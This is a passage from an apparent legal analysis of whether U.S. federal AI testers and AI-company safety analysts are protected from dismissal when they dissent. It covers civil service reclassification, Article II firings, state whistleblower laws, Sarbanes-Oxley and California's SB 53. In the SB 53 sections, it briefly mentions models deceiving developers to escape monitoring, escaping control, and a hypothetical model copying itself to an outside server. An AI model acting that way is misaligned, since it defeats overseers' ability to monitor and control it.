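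Trump argued in the June order that voters choose a president who must govern through subordinates, so he must be able to remove officials who influence policy if they misbehave or do poor work. He cited surveys in which barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believed they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct, and a quarter believed they could do so for seriously poor performance. Two-thirds of senior executives said their agencies rarely or never reassigned or dismissed underperforming managers. Trump also directed that agencies fill the posts on merit, not political affiliation, and set aside a separate bonus pool for people who do outstanding work in them.

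These surveys measure the beliefs of supervisors, some of whom may never have tried to remove anyone. Those beliefs still matter, because a manager who expects to fail probably won't try. But the schedule goes further than the supervisors' complaint, because it does not limit dismissals to misconduct or poor work. Bednar points out that Trump's January 2025 order also provided for removing employees who fail to "faithfully implement administration policies to the best of their ability". A manager could apply those words to an analyst whose findings keep delaying a project the president wants, and the analyst would have no hearing at which to argue that she was doing her job.

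Bednar and other scholars have warned that the schedule could politicize the workforce to a degree not seen since nineteenth-century patronage. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works on federal management, makes a similar charge and adds that the career Senior Executive Service, the top layer of permanent managers, has shrunk by nearly 30 percent since the end of 2024. Bednar also thinks the list fits its legal justification badly, since many of the posts deal with procurement, personnel and budgets. The administration could answer that whoever controls a budget influences policy, but that reasoning would extend the exclusion to a great many jobs.

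The 8,000 employees are well under 1 percent of the federal workforce, but many of them supervise others. A tenured analyst may now report to a manager who has no tenure. If the manager passes the analyst's warning up to officials who do not want to hear it, they can dismiss the manager at will. The order could therefore make dissent less effective, even when it comes from analysts who keep all their rights.

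### The lawsuits against the schedule

The National Treasury Employees Union sued over Schedule F in 2020, dropped the case after Biden revoked the order, and sued again on the day Trump restored it. The American Federation of Government Employees and two advocacy groups, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility and the Government Accountability Project, have also sued. Most of this litigation was on hold until the president named specific posts. Bednar expected the June order to restart it.

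One dispute is over whether the president had sufficient grounds to take posts out of the competitive service, which Congress allows only when "necessary" for "conditions of good administration". In *NTEU v. Horner*, the D.C. Circuit rejected an earlier reclassification because OPM had not backed up its claim that new hiring examinations would cost too much. OPM replies that this time it has explained its reasons at length. Trump recited the required finding in his June order. If a court decides that it may review a president's finding, it could still ask whether he had evidence for it.

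The parties also disagree about what "policy-making" and the related terms mean. Since 2024, courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The Congressional Research Service considers it unclear whether this also applies to a president's reading in an executive order. Bednar suspects that the administration began with senior managers because they fit the terms best. If it wins in court over the managers, it can cite the ruling when it moves posts that fit less clearly.

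Finally, employees who already had tenure can argue, following the reasoning of *Loudermill*, that it was their property and that the government may not take it without notice and a hearing. Bednar considers this a serious argument but expects the Supreme Court to be more hostile to it than the lower courts would be. Even if it succeeds, it may not help people who take these posts after tenure is removed, since they never had it. Congress could settle the question for everyone by limiting the executive branch's power to reclassify posts, as the proposed Saving the Civil Service Act would do.

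### An appeals board under the president's control

An analyst who keeps her tenure still depends on the MSPB to enforce it. The Board has three seats and needs two members to decide a case. Vacancies alone, without any dismissals, left it without a quorum from January 2017 to March 2022, and for the last three of those years it had no members. Its administrative judges kept hearing cases, but the losing side could not get a decision from the Board. This was one reason Francis Yomi, the Navy technician, waited so long for a final order. While the Board had no members, OSC also had nobody who could order a stay to keep a whistleblower at work.

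In February 2025 Trump removed Cathy Harris, a member of the Board, although the statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He also removed the Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger, that month. Both sued. Dellinger dropped his case in March, after an appeals court let his removal take effect while the case was pending, but Harris continued hers. The Board again lacked a quorum when Mary Comans, a dismissed federal executive, sued later that year, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Comans v. Executive Office of the President*. The Board regained its quorum in October.

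On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a member of the Federal Trade Commission, that the president must be able to remove his "subordinates." It overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had let Congress protect the members of such commissions. The next day the Court declined to hear Harris's appeal, leaving in place a D.C. Circuit ruling that Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove members of the MSPB.

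According to *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026), the Board has stopped calling itself "independent" in its public descriptions, and the administration has moved the attorney-advisers who draft its decisions into Schedule Policy/Career. If the analyst appeals her removal, the lawyer who drafts the Board's opinion and the members who sign it can all lose their jobs for displeasing the president.

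Board members whom the president can dismiss may still rule against an agency, and an analyst who loses can still go to court. But judges defer to the Board on the facts. If the Board finds that a manager dismissed her for four late reports rather than for her dissent, and the agency has records of them, a court would probably let that finding stand, even if an independent board would have decided the other way.

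### Dismissals under Article II alone

The administration has also removed tenured employees without using the civil service statutes. NOTUS's *Trump’s Power to Fire Federal Employees Can Be Challenged in Court* describes form letters that cite the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution, which vests the executive power in him. A news summary from AllMind with the same title reports at least 158 such letters at the Justice Department.

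The theory behind the letters depends on a constitutional distinction between officers and employees. An officer exercises "significant authority" under federal law. Principal officers, such as cabinet secretaries, need Senate confirmation. Inferior officers, such as federal prosecutors and immigration judges, work under them. Everyone else is an employee. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Supreme Court held that when Congress lets a department head appoint inferior officers, it may also limit their removal. The administration contends that *Perkins* covers only officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. It takes that wording from a 2020 Supreme Court decision and argues that *Slaughter* supports this reading.

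The MSPB accepted the administration's view in *Jackler* and *Jaroch*, where its two members held that Article II leaves them no jurisdiction over the removal of an inferior officer. Baker and colleagues warn that this covers anyone an agency can characterize as an inferior officer. According to Senator Van Hollen's office, the full Federal Circuit has agreed to review the Board's ruling that the attorney general may remove immigration judges at will. The office has joined a brief against the ruling.

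Two trial judges have disagreed with the Board. Comans was chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency until the administration dismissed her in February 2025. The government argued before the MSPB that the Board could not hear a removal based on Article II, but when she sued, it argued that only the Board could hear her case. Judge Michael Nachmanoff rejected the second argument, reasoning that Congress had sent the Board removals carried out under the civil service statutes and that the government had said hers was not one. He then ruled that *Perkins* remains good law after *Slaughter*. In July 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia entered judgment for her on three of seven counts in *Comans v. Executive Office of the President* (2026).

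The other case concerned Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor in Manhattan for nearly ten years, whose supervisors had consistently praised her work. In July 2025 the Justice Department dismissed her by email, citing only Article II and "the laws of the United States". She alleged that the real reason was her father, the former FBI director James Comey, whom Trump regards as an enemy, or her perceived politics. In *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (2026), Judge Jesse Furman held on October 26 that the dismissal violated the Civil Service Reform Act and that Article II did not excuse it. He wrote that the government's theory "flies in the face of nearly two centuries of Supreme Court precedent".

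Tenure allowed Comey to win on the written pleadings because the department had dismissed her without giving cause or following any procedure. She did not have to prove why it had dismissed her. A whistleblower claim would have required her to show that she had made a protected disclosure. The ruling came fifteen months after she lost her job, and Furman awarded her back pay and retroactive reinstatement only up to December 20, 2025, because he inferred that she had taken another post on that date.

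The protection may also be temporary. The Justice Department plans to appeal, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ defends Maurene Comey's firing; Judge Furman rules it unlawful* (2026), and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges. More cases are on the way, including one in which a judge in December let a former immigration judge challenge an Article II dismissal (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*).

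Baker and colleagues think *Perkins* remains good law, because a superior can always overrule an inferior officer and the president can remove the superior. But they call the route into court narrow, since it depends on the government having disclaimed the civil service statutes and relied on the Constitution alone. Employees can also try to reach court by arguing that the Board no longer works as Congress intended. In May 2026 the Supreme Court reversed an appeals court that had relied on that argument, because no party had raised it, and two justices added that it was wrong in any case. Without either route, a dismissed employee would have to start at the Board, which has already adopted the government's position.

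Most safety analysts are probably employees, not officers, so the Article II theory should not apply to them. Whether Comans was an officer was a close question, even though she managed about 450 people and a budget of roughly $45 billion. Baker and colleagues conclude that she probably was, because regulations let her approve certain disaster costs. They treat technical advice to superiors as the work of an employee. The argument would then not apply to an analyst who only writes memos, however senior she is, but it might apply to an inspector with legal power to halt a release. If the Supreme Court abandons *Perkins*, an analyst who is given authority to stop a dangerous system could lose the tenure that would let her use that authority.

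### The job status of federal AI testers

The closest federal counterpart to a safety team at an AI company is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. The jobs it has advertised recently are less secure than the permanent posts that Congress designed the civil service protections for.

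CAISI has advertised for a cyber evaluator, a biology evaluator and someone to devise new ways of testing AI (NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, 2026). All three jobs use direct-hire authority, a shortcut for occupations with too few candidates. Under the cyber and frontier assessment notices, NIST may extend the appointment "up to four years without further competition". That wording suggests a term appointment, which NIST has defined as one for work lasting more than one year but less than four. If so, NIST can let a tester's appointment expire without giving a reason.

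Her first year may be especially insecure. Under both notices, she may have to serve a one-year trial period. Her employment would then end unless the agency certified in writing that keeping her "advances the public interest". The agency may consider its own "needs and interests" in deciding. A manager tired of her objections could leave the certificate unsigned, and she would lose her job without his having to dismiss her. Both jobs are outside the union bargaining unit. The cyber job also requires a top-secret clearance, which gives the agency another way to remove her.

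Some people who work with CAISI may not be federal employees. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researchers alongside federal hires. If a university or company employs a guest researcher, protection against dismissal depends mainly on that employer.

The testers came close to mass dismissal in early 2025. In February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs, including those at the AI Safety Institute. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) put the number at roughly 500. On March 3, NIST dismissed 73 people. Of these, 42 worked in the offices that subsidize semiconductor manufacturing, and none were technical staff, according to Axios (2025), so that round appears to have spared the testers. Because the planned cuts were aimed at everyone on probation,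 they are not evidence of retaliation for anyone's views on AI safety.

It is less clear whether the June 2026 order reclassified any of them. The Commerce Department was among the five departments with the most positions on the list. The higher grade in the frontier assessment notice requires experience equivalent to GS-14, close to the level where the conversions were concentrated. The duties also include presenting findings to government officials. But Bednar names no AI testers among the scientists he found in the appendix, and a short-term technical post does not fit well in a schedule meant for senior career officials.

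CAISI's leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026 the Commerce Department dropped its plan to appoint a former Anthropic researcher named Burns as director and instead chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The department said only that it was going in a different direction. Fall resigned after three months, Morris reported in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*, and NIST's director took over temporarily. A tester on a one-year trial could therefore start under one director and need approval from another.

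The Article II theory is probably a smaller threat to these testers. NIST describes pre-release testing as voluntary for AI companies, so a tester who finds a dangerous flaw can report it but cannot forbid the release. She therefore seems to be an employee in the constitutional sense, and the theory does not cover employees.

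## What general employment law gives staff at AI companies

Section 2922 of California's Labor Code presumes that a job with no fixed term is at will, so if an AI company in San Francisco fires an analyst over a safety memo, she has to find a law that forbids the firing. Most of the laws available to her grew out of scandals such as price-fixing and accounting fraud, and they protect employees who report illegal conduct much more than those who report danger.

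### Dismissal against public policy

The oil company Atlantic Richfield dismissed Gordon Tameny in 1975, after he had worked there for 15 years. It recorded the reasons as "incompetence" and "unsatisfactory performance". Tameny alleged that it had really dismissed him for refusing to push independent gas stations into an illegal price-fixing scheme. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield Co.* (1980), the Supreme Court of California held that an employer commits a tort, or civil wrong, if it dismisses someone for refusing to commit a crime. The employee can then seek punitive damages as well as compensation.

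Judges have kept this exception to the at-will rule narrow. An employee must base her claim on a public policy in a constitution, a statute or a regulation that carries out a statute. The Supreme Court of California added regulations to that list in *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co.* (1998). Richard Green, who inspected aircraft parts, complained to managers and the company's president for two years that the company was shipping parts that had failed his team's inspections. He never complained to an outside agency. In 1991 the company closed the night shift and dismissed him, but it kept several other night-shift inspectors, some of them less experienced. The court let his claim proceed because federal regulations on aircraft safety supplied the public policy.

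Green's position was close to that of an AI safety analyst, since his job was to catch dangerous products and he dissented only inside the company. But he could cite federal rules on how to make aircraft parts. If no law requires a company to test a model, an analyst who objects to its release has nothing comparable to cite. The court repeated its earlier holding that the tort is "not a vehicle for enforcement of an employer's internal policies", so she cannot rely on the company's own testing rules either.

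### California's whistleblower statute

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, last amended by *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023), forbids employers from retaliating against an employee who reports what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. She can report it to a government agency, someone with authority over her, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it. The section does not list journalists, though federal employees can often make protected disclosures to them.

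The California statute suits a safety analyst well in two ways. It applies even if reporting problems is part of her job, whereas Richard Ceballos lost his constitutional claim because he spoke as part of his. It also forbids the company to punish her because it believes she "may disclose" something, which could help an analyst whose manager dismisses her before she has contacted anyone outside.

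The main gap is still that the section does not cover lawful dangers. If a company legally releases a model that gives novices useful help in making a pathogen, an analyst who reports it is protected only if she can point to a violation, such as the company illegally sending a regulator a false account of its tests. This boundary is odd because California does treat reports of unsafe working conditions as whistleblowing when the danger is to employees, according to a whistleblower notice posted by CSUDH, a state university. The analyst would therefore be protected if she reported a laboratory hazard that threatened two colleagues, but not if she reported a lawful product that threatened the public.

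The section also protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that "would result in" a violation. Like its federal counterpart, this clause does not expressly protect an employee who refuses because of an honest mistake about the law.

The section does not apply to action an employer takes against someone who violates the confidentiality of "trade secret information". A company could argue that unpublished test results are trade secrets and that it dismissed the analyst for sending them outside. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives her immunity from trade-secret liability if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. That immunity stops the company from winning a trade-secret suit against her over the disclosure, but it does not get her job back.

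Independent contractors fall outside the statute. LawAI considers this a serious omission because AI companies often use contractors for safety evaluations and for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A freelance tester with several clients probably has no claim under the statute, but a contractor who works full-time for one company for years might persuade a court that she is an employee. The definition of "employer" also includes some businesses that obtain workers through a labor contractor, so some agency staff may have a claim against the AI company itself.

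### Proving retaliation in California

Section 1102.6 applies the contributing-factor test to these claims, with the same standards of proof as the federal system. For years some courts ignored the section and required employees to prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext.

In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022), the Supreme Court of California held that an employee who claims whistleblower retaliation does not have to show that the employer's stated reason for dismissing her was false. She can meet her burden by showing that her complaint contributed to the dismissal, even if legitimate reasons did too. Wallen Lawson, who sold paint in Southern California, said that his supervisor had told him to mix slow-selling paint in the wrong shades, so that a retailer would have to discount it and his employer would not have to buy it back. He complained to the company's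 ethics hotline, and the company eventually told the supervisor to stop the practice but left him in charge of evaluating Lawson. Some months later the supervisor recommended dismissing Lawson for poor performance. Lawson had often missed his sales targets, so he had trouble showing that this reason was false, and a federal trial court ruled against him because he had not done so.

Under the decision, an analyst with real faults, such as one who has handed in four reports late, does not have to prove that her manager was indifferent to the lateness.

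Section 98.6 creates a rebuttable presumption in the employee's favor if the employer acts against her within 90 days of the protected activity. The section covers conduct protected by the chapter that contains section 1102.5, so an analyst who reports a violation on March 3 and loses her job on March 20 should be able to use the presumption. She can seek reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. The penalty goes to her rather than the state, but it is too small on its own to deter a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

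### New York's protection for reports of danger

An analyst in a New York office may have a better claim. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*) protects an employee who reports a practice that she reasonably believes either breaks the law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The older version, reproduced in Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Old Labor Law Section 740*, required an actual violation that also created such a danger, so an employee who was mistaken about the law had no protection.

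The current section also covers former employees and independent contractors who are not themselves employers, including freelance testers, whom California's law leaves out. It protects an employee who "objects to" a dangerous practice as well as one who reports it, so an analyst's memo to her manager might be enough if it describes a substantial and specific danger. A memo that says only that too few tests were run would be ordinary dissent, which the section does not protect.

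Before going to a public body, an analyst must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will do nothing. An analyst whose manager has read her memo and approved the release would often fit the second exception.

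New York's wording resembles the federal phrase over which Vaughn Standley, the Energy Department engineer, lost his case. A company could therefore raise the same objection to a warning about an unlikely catastrophe, although state courts do not have to follow the Federal Circuit. The New York section also lacks an express contributing-factor test. An employer has a defense if it acted on other grounds, and the text does not require it to prove those grounds by clear and convincing evidence. An employee whose claim has no basis in law or fact may have to pay the employer's legal fees.

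### Fraud on investors

Federal law also protects some employees if they can describe the problem as fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids publicly traded companies to retaliate against employees who report, even just to a supervisor, what they reasonably believe is criminal fraud or a violation of securities law. Releasing a dangerous model may not in itself be fraud, but a company may commit fraud if it tells investors that the model passed tests it failed. The Act would protect an analyst who knew the results and reported the false claim, though it would not protect a report about the danger itself.

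Trevor Murray's case shows how long such a claim can take. He wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS and had to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He told a supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to support their business strategy. UBS dismissed him in early 2012, about a month after his second complaint and soon after a strong performance review. A jury awarded him $903,300. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that he did not have to prove a retaliatory motive, but it left open another UBS objection, about the meaning of "contributing factor".

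The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss Murray. In *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that this definition was too broad because the whistleblower's report must have helped cause the dismissal. The court gave the example of a company that consults a lawyer about the risk of a lawsuit before it dismisses a whistleblower. Her report affected the way the company handled the dismissal, but it may not have helped cause it. One judge dissented. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the ruling also relieved UBS of paying $1.77 million for Murray's legal bills. The court sent the case back for further proceedings, thirteen years after Murray lost his job.

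Murray asked the Supreme Court to step in again, counting eight appeals courts that use the broader definition in his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), but the Court declined the case in November 2025. The Second Circuit's list of decisions with the broader wording includes one from the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. An analyst may therefore find a Sarbanes-Oxley claim easier to prove in San Francisco than in New York, the reverse of the position under state law. The Second Circuit also noted that the statute for federal employees has a broader test.

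Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, an employee who wins a retaliation case can recover double back pay. She can also sue directly in federal court, while a Sarbanes-Oxley claimant must first complain to the Labor Department, normally within 180 days. But in *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018) explains. Paul Somers had complained only to senior managers before Digital Realty dismissed him. Similarly, an analyst who first raises a suspected fraud with her manager has no Dodd-Frank protection if the manager dismisses her before she reports it to the SEC.

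### When an AI company sells shares to the public

Sarbanes-Oxley has long covered AI staff at listed companies such as Google and Meta, and it now covers more of the industry. SpaceX, which has an AI division, went public in June 2026, and Anthropic's shares began trading that November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI submitted a confidential filing in June 2026 but had not decided when to list (Wehner, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, 2026). A confidential filing does not by itself bring a company's staff under Sarbanes-Oxley.

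When an AI company goes public, its safety analysts also have more company statements to check. A public company must describe its business and material risks to investors, and at an AI company these can include the safety of its models. If the company tells shareholders that an independent team reviews every release, an analyst who knows of an exception has something to report that she might not have had before the listing.

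The Sarbanes-Oxley Act can also protect people who do not work for the listed company. Congress extended it to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court applied it to employees of a public company's contractors in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014) (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2026). An employee of a paid testing firm might therefore have a claim, but a researcher who tests models under an unpaid partnership would have a harder time showing that her organization is a contractor.

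### How contracts raise the price of objecting

An analyst with a good legal claim may still decide not to risk using it. Her employment contract affects what she may say, how much money she could lose and where she can bring a case.

Confidentiality clauses typically cover unpublished research, which includes most of what a safety team produces. Non-disparagement clauses forbid criticism even when it reveals no secret. Section 1102.5 bars California employers from adopting or enforcing policies that prevent employees from reporting suspected violations to the authorities. Another California law requires many non-disparagement agreements to let employees discuss unlawful acts in the workplace. Both laws concern illegal conduct, so neither clearly helps an analyst who wants to tell the public about a lawful but dangerous release.

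The SEC's Rule 21F-17 is stronger. It forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held company, agreed to pay $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing employees give up whistleblower awards. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to write a similar ban for AI safety disclosures, because a rule against impeding reports takes effect before anyone has made one. A rule that only makes a clause unenforceable leaves it in the contract, where an employee without a lawyer may think it is binding.

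Unvested equity can deter an analyst from speaking out even if her contract doesn't restrict speech. Suppose she joins with shares worth $2 million that vest in equal monthly parts over four years. If the company dismisses her after 18 months, she keeps $750,000 and forfeits $1.25 million. A retaliation award would normally cover her lost salary, but Gitau and colleagues report that the case law on unvested equity is unsettled, so she cannot be sure that winning would restore the larger part of her loss. Vested shares are usually safe, although OpenAI's exit agreements once put them at risk too.

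Many employers also require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a court. Federal law generally allows this, including for claims under section 1102.5. Congress made an exception for whistleblower claims under Sarbanes-Oxley, so an arbitration agreement signed before the dispute is unenforceable for those claims. Appeals courts have not extended that exception to retaliation claims under Dodd-Frank. An arbitrator has to apply the same law as a judge, but the hearing is usually private and sets no precedent, so other analysts learn little from it about what the law protects. An arbitration clause does not prevent an analyst from reporting a violation to the government.

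A foreign analyst who loses her job may also have to leave the country. A worker on an H-1B visa, the main visa for skilled professionals, generally has up to 60 days after her job ends to find a new sponsor, change her status or leave. New York law counts a threat to report an employee to the immigration authorities as retaliation. But an ordinary dismissal starts the 60 days without any such threat, and a retaliation case will take far longer than that to resolve.

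### Which company promises an employee could enforce

Some AI companies have promised more than the law requires. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models, Anthropic promised to let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously and to protect them from retaliation. It also promised that non-disparagement clauses would not stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI's published Raising Concerns Policy forbids retaliation against staff who report suspected breaches of the law or company policy. Anthropic's promise about non-disparagement is unusual because it covers public statements, even when the concern does not involve illegal conduct.

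The promise to exempt safety concerns from non-disparagement clauses is also the easiest of these promises for an employee to benefit from. If the company keeps it, there is no clause to enforce against her for raising such concerns, and she does not need to sue anyone. She can use a promise not to retaliate only after the company has broken it.

To enforce that promise in California, she would probably have to show that it was part of her contract, because the tort claim does not enforce internal policies. In *Foley v. Interactive Data Corp.* (1988), the Supreme Court of California accepted that an employer's conduct and personnel policies can create an implied promise to dismiss only for good cause. But most technology workers sign offer letters that describe the job as at will, and in *Guz v. Bechtel National, Inc.* (2000) the same court noted that a signed at-will term usually defeats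 an implied promise to the contrary. An analyst could reply that a ban on retaliation is compatible with at-will employment because it rules out only one reason for dismissal. That argument is reasonable, but a company can weaken it by stating that its policy creates no contractual rights.

*Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000) allowed a California employer to end even a binding policy of indefinite length after a reasonable time, if it gave reasonable notice and did not take away benefits that employees had already earned. A company could therefore withdraw its protections before a controversial release. Under SB 53, however, the largest developers can violate state law by breaching their published safety frameworks.

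### The employers' case for at-will employment

Employers have reasons to prefer at-will employment that are unrelated to silencing critics. AI companies release new models every few months, so an appeal that lasted years, like Francis Yomi's, could continue through several generations of models. A manager may also struggle to prove that an analyst does poor work in a field with few settled standards. An analyst who exaggerates every risk can delay useful products and make colleagues less likely to notice a real warning, yet each of her reports may look defensible on its own. If the company had to prove cause to fire her, it might keep her for years.

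The argument from confidentiality is weaker. A company that distrusts an employee has good reason to cut off her access to unreleased models at once. At-will employment lets it do so by dismissing her the same day, but it could instead suspend her access and keep paying her while someone reviews the dispute. The cost would be small compared with what these companies spend on computing.

Employers also worry that whistleblower law will make them liable for honest decisions. UBS and its supporters raised this concern in Murray's case, and the Supreme Court answered that the second step of the contributing-factor test already protects such employers. That protection favors companies that keep good records. A young company whose managers rarely write reviews may lack clear and convincing evidence of its reason for a decision, even if the reason was good. In practice, the law therefore pushes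 it to keep the records that at-will employment was supposed to make unnecessary.

California makes at-will employment less harsh by refusing to enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. An experienced analyst who is dismissed may find another job within weeks, whereas a civil servant who specializes in nuclear detection has few other possible employers. A new job limits the harm to the analyst, but her former company will decide on its next release without her input.

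## What SB 53 and the federal AI bills add, clause by clause

For an analyst at an AI company, the largest gap in general employment law is in protection for warnings about dangers that involve no illegal conduct. California partly closed this gap in January 2026, when SB 53 began protecting some employees who warn of a catastrophe, even if nobody has broken the law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress, would protect more people, in every state, and cover smaller dangers.

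### Whom SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) imposes safety duties on companies that build the most powerful AI models. It also adds sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the Labor Code, which protect employees who report on those companies. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year counts as "large" and has extra duties. In January 2026, LawAI identified only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was large. More companies have probably passed the computing threshold since then, but an analyst at a smaller company may need to find out how much computing power her employer has used in training before she knows whether SB 53 applies.

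The strongest protection is for a "covered employee", an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that causes injury or property loss. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

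An analyst who tests models for these dangers is clearly covered, but coverage of other staff is less certain. LawAI notes that a broad reading would cover anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might cover only part of the safety team. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

Other employees can still use section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law, to report violations of SB 53. Suppose a product designer learns that a model gives novices expert help with nerve gas. She is protected if she reports that the company lied about this in its published risk assessment. If the company has been truthful and the release is legal, only a covered employee is protected for reporting the danger. Like section 1102.5, the new sections do not cover independent contractors.

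### Safety promises that became legal duties

A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53's transparency rules as well as a catastrophic risk. Those rules require a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses one extensively in-house, and how it uses outside testers. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Frontier developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

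These duties give an analyst something like the aircraft regulations that Richard Green, the parts inspector, relied on. Suppose a large developer's framework promises that an outside team will test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, and the company skips the test. The analyst can report a breach of the law without estimating how many people might die. Before SB 53, she could have reported only a breach of company policy.

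The protection depends on how much the company has promised. A framework that commits it only to "appropriate" testing will be hard to breach. The company can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. It could therefore drop a testing requirement shortly before a release that would have violated it.

### More than 50 people or $1 billion

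If the company has broken no rule, the analyst must show reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

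The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. LawAI points out that the definition excludes cyberattacks directed by a person, however large. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity, so an analyst who objects to a lawful military use of a model cannot rely on it.

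The single-incident rule leaves out harms that build up across separate incidents. If a model gave dangerous medical advice that killed 300 people one at a time, or helped with ten separate poisonings that each killed 30, an analyst could not report it as a catastrophic risk.

LawAI calls the threshold unprecedented and worries that it will deter reports, because analysts can rarely calculate the harm from a new technology precisely. The Legislature had a reason to set it high, since its findings call for targeted rules that balance AI's benefits against its material risks, and a high threshold spares companies from assessing every way a model might hurt someone. That reasoning is stronger for duties that cost a company money every day than for whistleblower protection. If SB 53 also protected an analyst who warned about 30 deaths, the company would have to refrain from punishing her but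 would not have to run any more tests.

SB 53 doesn't say how likely a catastrophe must be for a warning about it to be protected. An analyst who thinks a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance can argue that the risk is foreseeable and material, and her employer can reply that the danger is too speculative to be "specific and substantial". Federal courts have already used reasoning like the employer's against Vaughn Standley, the Energy Department engineer.

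### Reasonable cause and good faith

SB 53 requires large developers to provide an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. This could help an analyst whose manager has ignored her memo, because the manager cannot keep her objection from the board.

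An employee can use SB 53's reporting channel if she believes in good faith that her information shows a catastrophic danger or a violation, but she is protected against retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. LawAI notes that she can therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and dismisses her.

Suppose an analyst misreads a test log and honestly concludes that a model has copied itself to an outside server. A colleague could have corrected her in five minutes, so a judge finds that she had no reasonable cause for her belief. She was entitled to use the anonymous channel, but the company could dismiss her for what she wrote. Anonymity may not help her much either, because if only four people worked on the test, the company can probably guess who reported it, and SB 53 does not expressly forbid it to investigate.

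The law also requires the company to provide a "reasonable" process but leaves the design of the channel largely to the company. LawAI fears that employees will not trust a channel run by the company's lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive they might want to report.

### Who can receive the report

A covered employee can take her concern to the California attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. She may use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. SB 53 does not define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports, is not on the list for reports of dangers that break no law, but an employee can report violations to it under section 1102.5.

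The developer may not use a contract or policy to prevent these reports, and it must tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice or by writing to them every year. The attorney general can pass a report to the Legislature, the governor or other agencies after considering risks to trade secrets and security. Employees' reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports with identifying details removed, which should be the first official account of how employees use the law.

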